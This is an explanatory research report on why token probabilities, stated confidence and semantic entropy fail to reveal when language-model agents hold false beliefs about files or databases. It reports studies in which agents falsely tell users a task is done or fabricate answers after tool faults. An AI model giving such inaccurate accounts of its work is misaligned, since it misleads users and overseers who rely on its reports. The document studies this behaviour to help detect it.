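# Why token-level confidence misses false beliefs about the environment in language-model agents

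## The agent, its environment and the ways its confidence is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Most of the actions are calls to tools, which search a database, run a command or edit a file. Since the model works by assigning probabilities to pieces of text, every action comes with numbers that look like a measure of confidence. These numbers are different from the probability that the agent is right about the files and databases it works on, as a simple case shows.

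Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a function that adds up invoices but leaves out the last one. The agent opens the file, finds the faulty line and calls its edit tool with a corrected line. The tool fails to save the change but returns "ok" anyway. The agent then tells the user, "Fixed the bug," although the file on disk is unchanged.

### Environment state, transcript and belief

An agent works in a loop. The model reads a task, given as text, and writes an action, also as text. The surrounding software recognises the action as a tool call, executes it and adds the tool's output, called the observation, to the text. The model then reads the lengthened text and writes its next action. An action and the observation that follows it make up a step, and the whole sequence from task to end is a run. The run above has two steps, opening the file and editing it, followed by a closing message.

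Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, model this loop as a random process. At each turn, the model draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on the current state and the latest observation. The environment returns a new observation, which depends on the action and the state, and a fixed rule updates the state. Their state has two parts. One is the log of all exchanges between agent, user and tools, which the agent can read in full. The other is the system's database, which is "not directly accessible to the agent" and which the agent can query only through tool calls.

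Those two parts can differ, so this report names them separately. The environment state is the actual state of the files, database, web page or other system on which the agent acts. The transcript is all the text in the model's context: the task, the model's earlier output and what the tools returned. In the invoice example, the environment state still includes the faulty line in the file, although the transcript includes an edit call and the word "ok".

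The agent's belief is the environment state that its words and actions imply. The term implies nothing about what happens inside the model. An agent that writes "Fixed the bug" and moves on to the next task believes, in this sense, that the file contains the new line. In some experiments, the agent assigns probabilities to possible states (90% that the file contains the new line, 10% that it does not), and its belief is that set of probabilities.

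A divergence is a mismatch between the agent's belief and the environment state. It is hidden when the transcript contains no sign of it, as with the unsaved edit, and visible when the transcript contains a sign that the agent overlooks, such as a "permission denied" message from the tool. A false success is a run, like the invoice run, that ends with the agent reporting the task done when the environment state shows otherwise.

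### Scores computed from token probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. For each position, the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that every value is positive and the values add up to 1. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. The network then repeats the computation for the next position, so each probability is conditional on all the text before it.

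Suppose the model wrote the message "Fixed the bug." as four tokens with probabilities of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The probability of the whole message is their product, 0.68. This product shrinks with every added token, so a long message scores low merely for being long. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms of the probabilities. Here the natural logarithms are −0.223, −0.105, −0.051 and −0.010, and their average, the mean log-probability, is about −0.097. The closer this is to zero, the more probable the text was per token.

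Perplexity expresses the mean log-probability on another scale. It is *e* raised to the power of minus that mean, here about 1.10. A model that gave every token it wrote a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, and one that gave each token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. The reciprocal of perplexity, here 0.91, is the geometric mean of the four token probabilities. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) uses this reciprocal, which conveniently lies between 0 and 1, and calls it length-normalised sequence probability.

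Entropy depends on the whole distribution at a position, including the tokens that the model did not write. To compute it, multiply each token's probability by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign. If the model gave 0.80 to "Fixed", 0.10 to "I" and 0.10 to "The" at the first position, the entropy would be 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230, or about 0.64. If the remaining 0.20 all went to "I", the entropy would be 0.50, although the probability of "Fixed" would be the same. An entropy of 0 means that one token has all the probability. The maximum for three tokens is about 1.10, when the probability is spread evenly. Researchers often see only the few most probable tokens at each position, and Bouchard and Chauhan compute entropy from the top five, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

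Token confidence is a common name for any score computed from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. Applying such a score to an agent requires two more choices. The first is which tokens to count, because a turn often mixes free-form reasoning with the action itself; Bouchard and Chauhan score only the tokens of the action. The second is how to combine the scores of separate turns into one score for the run. If three turns score 0.97, 0.62 and 0.95, their mean is 0.85, their minimum is 0.62 and the last value is 0.95, so a reported "confidence" means little unless the reader knows which of these was used.

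### Scores that come from asking or repeating

One can also ask the model how sure it is. The number it writes is its stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) have the model give a number alongside its final answer, and they divide that number by 100. For whole runs, Bouchard and Chauhan ask for a yes or no on whether the run succeeded and the probability that this guess is right, so a "no" at 0.9 counts as a confidence of 0.1 in success. The model generates the number as text, so the number has its own token probability. A model might write "95" with a token probability of 0.99 or 0.40, but its stated confidence is 0.95 either way.

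P(True) falls between the two approaches. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) have a model answer a question, then show it the question and its answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. They measure the probability the model assigns to the option "True" rather than using a written reply. Bouchard and Chauhan apply the method to agents by showing the model the transcript up to its final action and asking whether the run succeeded. P(True) is therefore also a token probability, but for a verdict on the work rather than for the text of the work itself. A model could assign a high probability to writing "Fixed the bug." next, yet assign only 0.6 to "True" when asked whether the run succeeded.

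The remaining approach repeats the task several times and measures how far the results agree, without using token probabilities or self-assessment. For questions with a single answer, Del and colleagues take the share of samples that match the most common answer, so six matching answers out of eight give a confidence of 0.75. Because agents do not always end with one answer, Bouchard and Chauhan also compare which tools the repeated runs used, or have another language model judge whether two runs reached the same outcome.

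### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score may do well in one of two respects and badly in the other. The first is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct predictions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hundred predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which eighty should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this match at every level of confidence.

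The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the cases into bins by confidence, takes in each bin the gap between the average confidence and the share of cases that turned out right, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the cases it holds:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each bin, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable.

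The other respect is ranking, or whether successes get higher scores than failures. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that failures tend to score higher than successes.

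Five invented runs, three of them successful, show how the two measures can differ. The ECE in the table uses two bins, one for scores up to 0.5 and one for scores above 0.5.

| Run | Outcome | Flat score | Inflated score | Spread score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 2 | success | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 3 | success | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| 4 | failure | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
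| 5 | failure | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| **ECE** | | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The flat score gives every run 0.60, and 60% of the runs succeed, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it cannot separate successful runs from failed ones, because every comparison of a success with a failure is a tie. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give this case, a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy, as the reason for reporting AUROC alongside ECE in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*.

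The inflated score has the opposite problem. It ranks every success above every failure, but it averages 0.97 when only 60% of the runs succeed, so its ECE is 0.37. AUROC depends only on order, so halving all five values would not change it. The spread score is the kind one might hope to see in practice. It ranks five of the six success-failure pairs correctly, and its only error is placing run 4, a failure at 0.75, above run 3, a success at 0.55.

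Some papers also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 yields 0.25. Both calibration and ranking affect the Brier score, which is 0.24 for the flat score, 0.37 for the inflated score and 0.18 for the spread score.

### Deciding whether a run succeeded

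All of these measures compare the score with an outcome, and several studies of agents take theirs from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which simulates a customer-service desk. The agent talks with a customer played by a second language model and uses tools to read and change a database of shop orders, airline reservations or telephone accounts. In the telephone tasks, the customer also has tools for operating a mock phone. At the end, a program checks the final state, such as whether the phone has a connection, and in some shop tasks a language model also judges what the agent did. An agent that tells the customer a refund has gone through fails the task if the database contains no record of the refund.

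That makes the benchmark good at catching false success. However, it grades the run rather than the agent's beliefs along the way. An agent may wrongly believe a booking is cancelled, discover the error in a later lookup, correct it and pass. It may also have every fact about the booking right and fail because it misapplied the airline's refund policy. An AUROC computed against these pass/fail results measures how well a score predicts success, which is only indirect evidence of whether any one belief is true.

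### Why anyone wants such a score

Confidence is appealing in practice because the agent can simply stop and ask a person whenever it falls below a chosen threshold. The idea is older than language-model agents. Guo and colleagues give the example of automated diagnosis, where control should pass to a human doctor when the network's confidence is low. Oh and colleagues propose much the same for agents that support clinical decisions. Bouchard and Chauhan envision agents that hand over to a person before taking a harmful or irreversible action.

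Both properties of a score matter to such a rule. With the flat score in the table, the rule stops all five runs at a threshold of 0.7 and none at 0.5. With the inflated score, it stops none at 0.7. A threshold of 0.965 would separate the successes from the failures perfectly, but finding it would require enough past runs. With the spread score, a threshold of 0.7 stops runs 3 and 5, which catches one failure and causes one needless question, but it misses the failure in run 4.

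The rule also needs the score before the action is executed. A score computed over the whole run, including the closing message, arrives after the edit, payment or deletion, when a person can at best undo the damage. A score for a single action can be ready before the software executes it. Token confidence is attractive for this purpose because it is available as soon as the model has written the action and requires no further model call.

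In the invoice example, an operator might apply the rule to the agent's closing message before it reaches the user. The geometric mean of its token probabilities was 0.91, above 0.7, so the message goes out and the user reads that the bug is fixed.

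## Why a probable next token can rest on a false belief

The closing message in the invoice example scored 0.91 because "Fixed the bug." is a natural sentence to write after an edit call and an "ok". The score was reasonable as a measure of how well the message fit the preceding text, but it had no connection to the file on disk, because the file's new contents never appeared in that text.

### The action depends on the transcript alone

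A language model is a function from text to probabilities. The same text gives the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between computers. If *h* is the transcript, *s* the environment state and *a* the next action, then

P(a | h, s) = P(a | h)

The state of the environment can affect the agent's action only through what the tools wrote into the transcript, so once the transcript is fixed, the action is independent of the state. This remains true when tokens are sampled at random, because the random numbers don't depend on the state either.

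An edit tool might return "ok" whether it saved the corrected line or saved nothing. If the transcripts are otherwise identical, the model assigns the same probability to every possible next token in both cases, so no score computed from those probabilities can show whether the line was saved. A much better model would face the same limit, because the input doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

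The same argument applies to P(True), stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers, and measurements of the network's internal activations. Each is computed from the same transcript, with at most a fixed question and some random numbers added, so none of them can distinguish the two worlds either.

In game theory, an information set is a group of states that a player cannot tell apart. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the idea to describe a model that imitates an expert without having the expert's information. Within an information set, the model cannot match its action to the state as the expert would. The state in which the file was saved and the state in which it was not form one information set until the agent opens the file again.

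This independence holds for a given transcript. Across many different transcripts, actions and states are closely related, or agents would be useless.

### A hundred edits that returned "ok"

Suppose a tool returns "ok" after every edit, but 10% of those edits change nothing. After each "ok", the agent has a 0.98 probability of telling the user that the bug is fixed. This probability is the same whether or not the edit worked, because the agent sees "ok" either way.

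Entropy puts doubt about the file and doubt about the action on one scale. With logarithms to base 2, its unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the remaining 0.02 all goes to one alternative action, the two entropies are:

State: −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

Action: −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 = 0.14 bits

The state entropy and the action entropy need not change together. If the tool failed half the time, the state entropy would rise to 1 bit, but the action entropy would stay at 0.14 bits unless the model's training or transcript reflected the higher failure rate.

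Because all hundred actions have the same score, any threshold stops either all of them or none. An operator who stops every action scoring below 0.9 stops none, so all ten failures go through. Raising the threshold to 0.99 stops all hundred, including the ninety that would have succeeded.

Perfect calibration would not help either. Suppose the operator asks after each edit, "Did the edit take effect?", and the agent gives the best probability that anyone could give from the transcript. That is 0.9 every time, so the answers behave like the flat score in the earlier table: perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.5. (Whole runs add a further difficulty, since calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run.)

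The 0.9 can still justify a general policy. If an unnoticed failure creates more than ten times as much work as reading the file back, the agent should read the file back after every edit. But the transcript of a first edit contains only "ok", so the agent would have to get the failure rate from the tool's documentation, from training or from earlier failures in the same run.

Reading the file back works because it adds an observation to the transcript. That observation contains the corrected line in ninety cases and the old line in the other ten. If the reading tool is reliable, the uncertainty about the file falls from 0.47 bits to zero, and the agent can act differently in the two groups of cases.

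### Hidden and visible divergence

The ten failures above were hidden divergences. Bayes' rule shows what separates them from visible ones:

odds of failure given *h* = prior odds of failure × P(h | edit failed) ÷ P(h | edit saved)

In a hidden divergence, the transcript is equally probable whether the edit failed or succeeded. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1, so even a perfect reader of the transcript learns nothing about this particular edit. A visible sign such as "permission denied" is far more probable when the edit failed, which makes the ratio large.

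Many signs are only partly informative. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 edits fail, and that the tool warns that the disk is nearly full after 40 of the failures (40%) and 18 of the 900 successes (2%). The probability of failure is then 40/58, or 0.69, after a warning and 60/942, or 0.06, without one. A perfectly calibrated reader would therefore put the chance that an edit worked at 0.31 with the warning and 0.94 without it. Its AUROC would be 0.69, but it could not distinguish the 60 failures without a warning from the 882 successes without one.

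Anything else in the transcript that tends to accompany failure, such as a very large file, has the same effect. Token confidence could therefore have an AUROC somewhat above 0.5 without contradicting the independence argument. Such a score would mean that some failures leave traces in the transcript and that these traces affect the model's probabilities.

A missing tool call is also visible in the transcript. If an agent writes that all tests pass but made no call to run them, a simple program can detect the mismatch by comparing the agent's claims with its calls.

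| Signal | Hidden divergence | Visible divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Cannot separate failed edits from saved ones | Can help if the sign changed the model's probabilities |
| Agreement between repeated answers from the same transcript | Cannot separate them | Can help if some answers take the sign into account |
| P(True) or stated confidence | At best gives the average failure rate | Can help if the question leads the model to use the sign |
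| Another model or a program that reads the transcript | At best gives the average failure rate | Can find a sign that the agent overlooked |
| A new observation, such as reading the file back | Can separate them if the observation is reliable | Can confirm the failure |
| A record outside the transcript, such as the disk's own log | Can separate them if the record covers the edit | Can confirm the failure |

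Token confidence cannot identify a mismatch between an agent's belief and its environment when the agent has seen no sign of it. This follows from how the model works, so an experiment can only illustrate it. But we need data to answer two open questions: how often agents overlook visible signs of a mismatch, and whether their token probabilities drop when they do.

### When doubt about the world does reach the action

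A reasonable objection is that a model that is uncertain about the file should also be uncertain about what to do next, so the probabilities of its actions should reflect its uncertainty about the state.

Ortega and colleagues give an example in which exactly this happens. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns to imitate the expert. The model then has to choose without knowing the location, which we can call θ. Its probability of opening box *a* is

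P(a) = sum over θ of P(a | θ) P(θ)

The locations are equally likely, so each box gets one half. The model's action is uncertain because the state is uncertain.

The same could happen with the edit if the model had learned from engineers who knew whether each save had worked, and who moved on if it had and repeated the edit if it had not. An imitator with a belief of 0.9 that the save had worked would move on with probability 0.9 and repeat the edit with probability 0.1. Its action entropy would be 0.47 bits, the same as the state entropy, and a cautious threshold would flag the step.

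Doubt about the environment affects the action's probability in this way only if three conditions hold. First, the model must have the doubt, and a model that takes "ok" at face value has none. Second, the possible states must call for different actions. Running the test suite is sensible whether or not the edit was saved, so its probability can be high either way. Third, the model must spread its probability across actions in proportion to how likely it believes each state is. Training that rewards good results instead pushes the model to put nearly all the probability on the action with the best expected result.

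That last condition can reverse what the score indicates. If an agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to its belief about a file and can easily check it, the best action is always to reopen the file. A well-trained agent might give that call a probability of 0.98. Its token confidence would then be high even though it is reopening the file because it is unsure about it.

Token confidence can carry information about doubt, so a step at which the model splits probability between checking and proceeding is probably worth reviewing. But the model computes those probabilities from the transcript. If the transcript is the same whether or not an edit was saved, the probabilities are the same too.

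### How an agent's own words become evidence

The box example also shows how an agent can stop doubting something it should still doubt. Suppose the model picks box 1 at random. Before it opens the box, the probability that the prize is inside is one half, because a random choice gives no information about the prize's location.

In the expert's demonstrations, the prize was in box 1 whenever the expert chose box 1. Suppose a model that has only learned to predict the expert's behaviour picks box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it infers that the prize is certainly there. It would have been equally certain about box 2 if it had picked that box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, in which the model takes its own action as evidence about the world.

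The proposed remedy comes from causal inference. The model should treat its own action as an intervention, written do(a), which means an action chosen without the knowledge that normally informs it. Unlike the expert's choice, the model's choice doesn't depend on the location, so it isn't evidence about the location. Then P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ), and the probability stays at one half.

In their small simulation, such imitators played a five-armed slot machine for twenty rounds. The best arm paid out with a probability of 0.75 and the others with 0.25, and the expert being imitated picked the best arm 60% of the time. One imitator that counted its own choices as evidence picked arm 3 nineteen times, although arm 1 was the best. All three imitators that treated their choices as interventions were mostly choosing arm 1 by the last five rounds. With three runs per method, the simulation illustrates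 the mechanism but can't show how common it is.

Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to language models, whose context mixes their own sentences with text from other sources. In the invoice example, suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.9 that its edit was saved, or odds of 9 to 1, and writes "Fixed the bug" without checking. People who write that sentence have usually checked first. Suppose that in human-written text it follows 80% of saved edits and 10% of unsaved ones. If the agent then reads its own sentence as it would read an engineer's, the odds become 72 to 1 and the belief rises to 0.986, even though the agent has received no new evidence from the environment. Later steps build on the stronger belief, and their token probabilities may well rise too.

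It is unclear how much this matters for current agents. The paper is theoretical, and it predicts only a small effect where observations are informative about the hidden facts. For example, a tool that reliably returned the contents of the changed file would soon correct the belief. The paper also describes a training method that avoids the problem, in which the model acts and an expert then supplies the action that would have been right at that point. Reinforcement learning on an agent's own runs might weaken the effect for a similar reason, because the model would be trained on the consequences of its own unchecked claims. The risk is greatest with a hidden divergence, where no observation contradicts the agent's sentence.

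### Many wordings, one meaning

Token probabilities can also be low when there is no doubt about the world. Suppose the agent has read the file back, found the corrected line and is about to report it. It could write "Fixed the bug.", "The bug is fixed." or one of three other equally good sentences. If each has a probability of 0.2, the five wordings have an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, about sixteen times the 0.14 bits of the agent that reported an unsaved edit. A threshold of 0.9 on the probability of the message would block the true report and allow the false one. Averaging over tokens does not solve this, because if the choice of wording falls on the first of four tokens and the other three have probabilities near 1, the geometric mean is still only 0.67.

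Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a repair called semantic entropy. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A smaller language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other in the context of the question, and if both implications hold, the answers go into one group.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

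"Semantic Uncertainty" gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three wordings is 0.94 nats. Merging the two Paris answers, which mean the same thing, leaves a split of 0.9 to 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats. This entropy over meanings, called semantic entropy, predicted whether answers were right better than ordinary entropy did on question-answering datasets.

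The 0.47 bits here equal the state entropy in the edit example only because both splits are 0.9 to 0.1. The first split is between the meanings of the model's possible answers about the capital of France, and the second is between a changed file and an unchanged one. If we ask the agent ten times from the same transcript whether the bug is fixed, it may say yes every time in different words. The method then puts all ten answers in one group and returns an entropy of zero, regardless of what is on the disk.

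A later paper on the method, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), targets confabulations, which it defines as answers that are both arbitrary and incorrect. These are only some of the false statements that models produce. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulated answers as ones that contradict each other when the same question is repeated. A false belief that rests on a false "ok" produces the same answer each time, so a method that relies on disagreement between answers misses it.

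Merging outputs that mean the same thing also does not remove all the variety in an agent's choices. Before editing a function, an agent might run the tests or search for other code that calls the function. Both are good choices, but they are different actions. High uncertainty at a step therefore does not show whether the agent lacks the knowledge to choose or has several valid choices, which Oh and colleagues list as an open problem.

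### Where the doubt goes in a formal account

In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh and colleagues set out a general formula for the uncertainty of a run. If U is an entropy or a negative log-probability, the total is a sum:

U(run) = U(start) + sum over turns of [U(action | previous state and observation) + U(observation | action and current state)]

The start term covers the task and the user's first request. Action uncertainty is how unpredictable the agent's next action is, and observation uncertainty is how unpredictable the reply from the tool or user is. The paper shows that earlier methods estimate parts of this sum. Methods for single questions usually keep only the uncertainty of the answer given the question, and methods for chains of reasoning combine the uncertainties of successive steps.

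For the unsaved edit, the formula's action term at the closing message is 0.14 bits, and the observation term is zero because the tool returns "ok" every time. Neither term includes the 0.47 bits of doubt about the file. The formula has no separate term for the state after each turn, because a fixed rule computes each state from the one before. The doubt can therefore enter only through the start term, if one treats the cause of the failure, such as a locked file, as an unknown fact about the system from the outset. Methods that average action uncertainties over the run omit the start term.

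The agent cannot read the database directly, so each action depends only on the log of exchanges and the latest observation, as the independence argument requires. The formula's notation could mislead here because it makes each action depend on the whole previous state, including the database.

Observation uncertainty is also hard to measure. One could estimate it by having the agent's model assign probabilities to the user's messages. When Oh and colleagues tried this with the simulated customers of *τ²-Bench*, the results differed markedly from the probabilities of the model that had written the messages. Scoring the messages with a neutral third model narrowed the gap in many cases. For the unsaved edit, however, even a perfect measurement would only confirm that "ok" was predictable.

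Oh and colleagues also sketch an uncertainty measure that can fall as well as rise during a run. It falls when the agent gathers information and its action is well grounded. A language model could judge the grounding by checking, among other things, whether tool results in the conversation confirm the facts the agent states. That check would catch a claim with no tool result behind it, but if a tool had returned "ok", it would accept the agent's claim "Fixed the bug" whether or not the bug was fixed. They acknowledge that their formulation may not suit unreliable observations and suggest modelling trust in tool outputs explicitly.

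In a partially observable Markov decision process, an older, standard model of acting without full information, the agent keeps an explicit probability for every possible state and updates these probabilities after each observation. Oh and colleagues note that a language-model agent has no such explicit record, only an implicit belief in its memory. An operator therefore can't look up the probability that the file changed, so some experiments ask the agent for it directly.

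### Tests of the separate links

The simplest step in this argument is that the probability of a model writing a statement can differ from the probability that the statement describes. In an experiment outside the agent setting, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die", and asked for only the result. They took five samples per prompt, then repeated the prompts with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added.

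GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat answered "heads" for the coin and "4" for the die every time. GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a token probability of about 1.0, although the true chance is 0.5. It gave "4" a probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the die was described as fair, although the true chance is 0.17. Yet both models could state the correct odds in follow-up conversations. The extra wording did not always help. With it, GPT-4.1's probability for its chosen Shakespeare play fell from 0.66 to 0.20, but DeepSeek-Chat's probability for its chosen playing card rose from about 0.6 to 0.99, although the true chance is 0.02.

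This example shows that a token probability is the probability that the model will write that token. It involves no false belief, because no coin was tossed and there was no result to be wrong about. A model told to name one result is arguably free to favour "heads", in which case the probability was never a forecast.

A good next step does not require a correct picture of the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, always makes a legal move when no column is full. On a board with a thousand rows, its moves are legal in more than 99% of states. Very different boards allow the same next move, and only a long sequence of moves would reveal the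 difference. Similarly, "run the tests" can be a good next step for a coding agent whether or not its beliefs about the environment are correct.

In their main experiment, they trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides between Manhattan intersections. The models' top choice was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. To test whether the models had a coherent map of the streets, the researchers gave them pairs of different routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination. A model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both routes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, models trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 or less, and one trained on random routes scored 0.50.

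Forced detours exposed the weakness. Without detours, the model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, that rate fell to 66%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The rate fell far less for the model trained on random routes. A similar gap appeared in large language models. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle but scored 0.21 on the corresponding test of whether it treated equivalent descriptions alike.

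These results concern whether moves are legal, not how confident the model is in them, and the taxi models were small and learned only from directions. The scores also depend on the minimum probability at which a move counts as accepted by the model, which Vafa and colleagues set at 1% in the taxi experiment. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends this work with adversarial sequences, partly to avoid such a sensitive threshold.

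The experiment closest to the agent's situation puts false text into the model's context. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) took 3,000 questions with supporting passages from two datasets and had a language model rewrite the passages to include plausible errors. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question fifteen times without a passage, fifteen times with the correct one and fifteen times with the false one.

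The false passages often led to consistently wrong answers. On questions that a model had mostly answered correctly without a passage and mostly got wrong with the false one, uncertainty became concentrated at lower values, even though the passage contradicted something the model could otherwise produce. This happened for all three models. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its top answer about the US president a logit of 30.6 with no passage. After reading a sentence saying that a person with an invented name had won the election, it gave the first token of that name a logit of 45.3.

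The analysis covers only questions on which the false passage prevailed, so it doesn't show how often models resist such passages or how uncertain they are when they do. Its uncertainty measure is also related to token confidence but not equivalent to it. The measure uses the size of the raw logits, averaged over the tokens where the model was least uncertain, and adding the same amount to every logit would change it without changing any token probability.

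In a separate test without the false passages, Zhou and colleagues found that mean log-probability ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.81, depending on the model and dataset. Token confidence is evidently somewhat useful when the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A false passage fills such a gap by supplying an answer, as does a tool that wrongly returns "ok".

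## Experiments in which tools fail and the agent's picture goes wrong

The unsaved edit in the earlier examples and its 10% failure rate were invented. Experimenters can produce real cases by using software that sits between an agent and its tools and withholds a result, alters it or replaces it with an error. Engineers call this fault injection. The experimenters know what the files and databases really contain, so they can check the agent's reports against them.

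Seven studies from 2026 use fault injection or a similar method. They measure agents' final answers, the final state of the environment, or what agents wrote and did after the fault. None measures token probabilities, so the studies can show when an agent's belief goes wrong, but not whether token confidence missed the error.

### Nine faults on a real file system

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a test environment called RetryRealistic. Its agents have eight tools for reading files, writing files, listing directories, checking whether a file exists, running shell commands, querying databases, requesting web pages and doing arithmetic. The files sit on a real operating system and the databases are real SQLite files, so an agent that tries to open a forbidden file gets the system's own error message. Only the web server is simulated, and it returns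 prepared pages.

Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and requires a minimum of two to seven tool calls, depending on the task. In each task, the fault affects one chosen call and occurs the first time the agent makes it. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are temporary, so each new attempt has a 50% chance of success. The other six faults persist however often the agent repeats the call, but every task has another way to reach the answer.

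The researchers tested agents built on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each agent three times on every compatible pair of task and fault, which gave 2,100 runs. Another language model compared each final answer with the true one. It marked an answer as fabricated if the answer asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the answer reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. Two other models graded the same runs and agreed with each other on 94% of them.

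Overall, 45.6% of the runs ended in a correct answer, 17.3% in fabrication and 37.1% in honest failure. Fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated in 19.0% of its runs. Kaynar and colleagues call the fabricated answers "confident", meaning that the agent asserted a value as fact, but they did not measure its confidence.

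In one case, a read returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up correctly but falsely believed they were all the rows, so it reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the full table gives $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues do not sort their faults into hidden and visible divergences, but their descriptions make it possible to do so:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Sign of the fault in the transcript |
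|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated but plausible data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | Often none (hidden) |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | Sometimes, in the data (either) |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | Error message (visible) |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | Error message (visible) |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% | Error message (visible) |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | Error message (visible) |
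| Command exits with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | Error message (visible) |
| File or item not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% | Error message (visible) |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | Error message (visible) |

Truncated data led to fabrication more than twice as often as any other fault. Denied permission was much harder to work around. Only 6.6% of runs with this fault ended correctly, while 78.1% ended in an honest report and 15.3% in a made-up answer. Agents thus tended to admit a failure when they saw an error message.

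The 38.3% probably understates the effect of truncation, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, it changed nothing, for example because the call had returned only one row.

The nine faults also affected different calls in different tasks, which could explain part of the contrast. A follow-up experiment on 27 tasks therefore kept the target call the same and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a partial result, in about 20% after a valid but empty one, and in 16.0% after an explicit denial. From partial data to a denial, the rate fell from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4 but only from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B, which often made up an answer even when the transcript showed that the data were unavailable.

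The paper concludes that the type of fault matters more than the model. In its data, the fault type does explain more of the variation in fabrication between runs (about 6%) than the model does (about 4%), but most of the variation comes from other sources, such as the task and chance.

### Silent ingestion

To explain why partial data lead to more false answers than an error does, Kaynar and colleagues propose what they call silent ingestion. In this account, the agent accepts the faulty data as valid when it first sees them, neither retries nor mentions a problem, and builds its answer on them. Another possible explanation is that the agent keeps retrying a failing call, fills its context with confusing messages and finally invents an answer.

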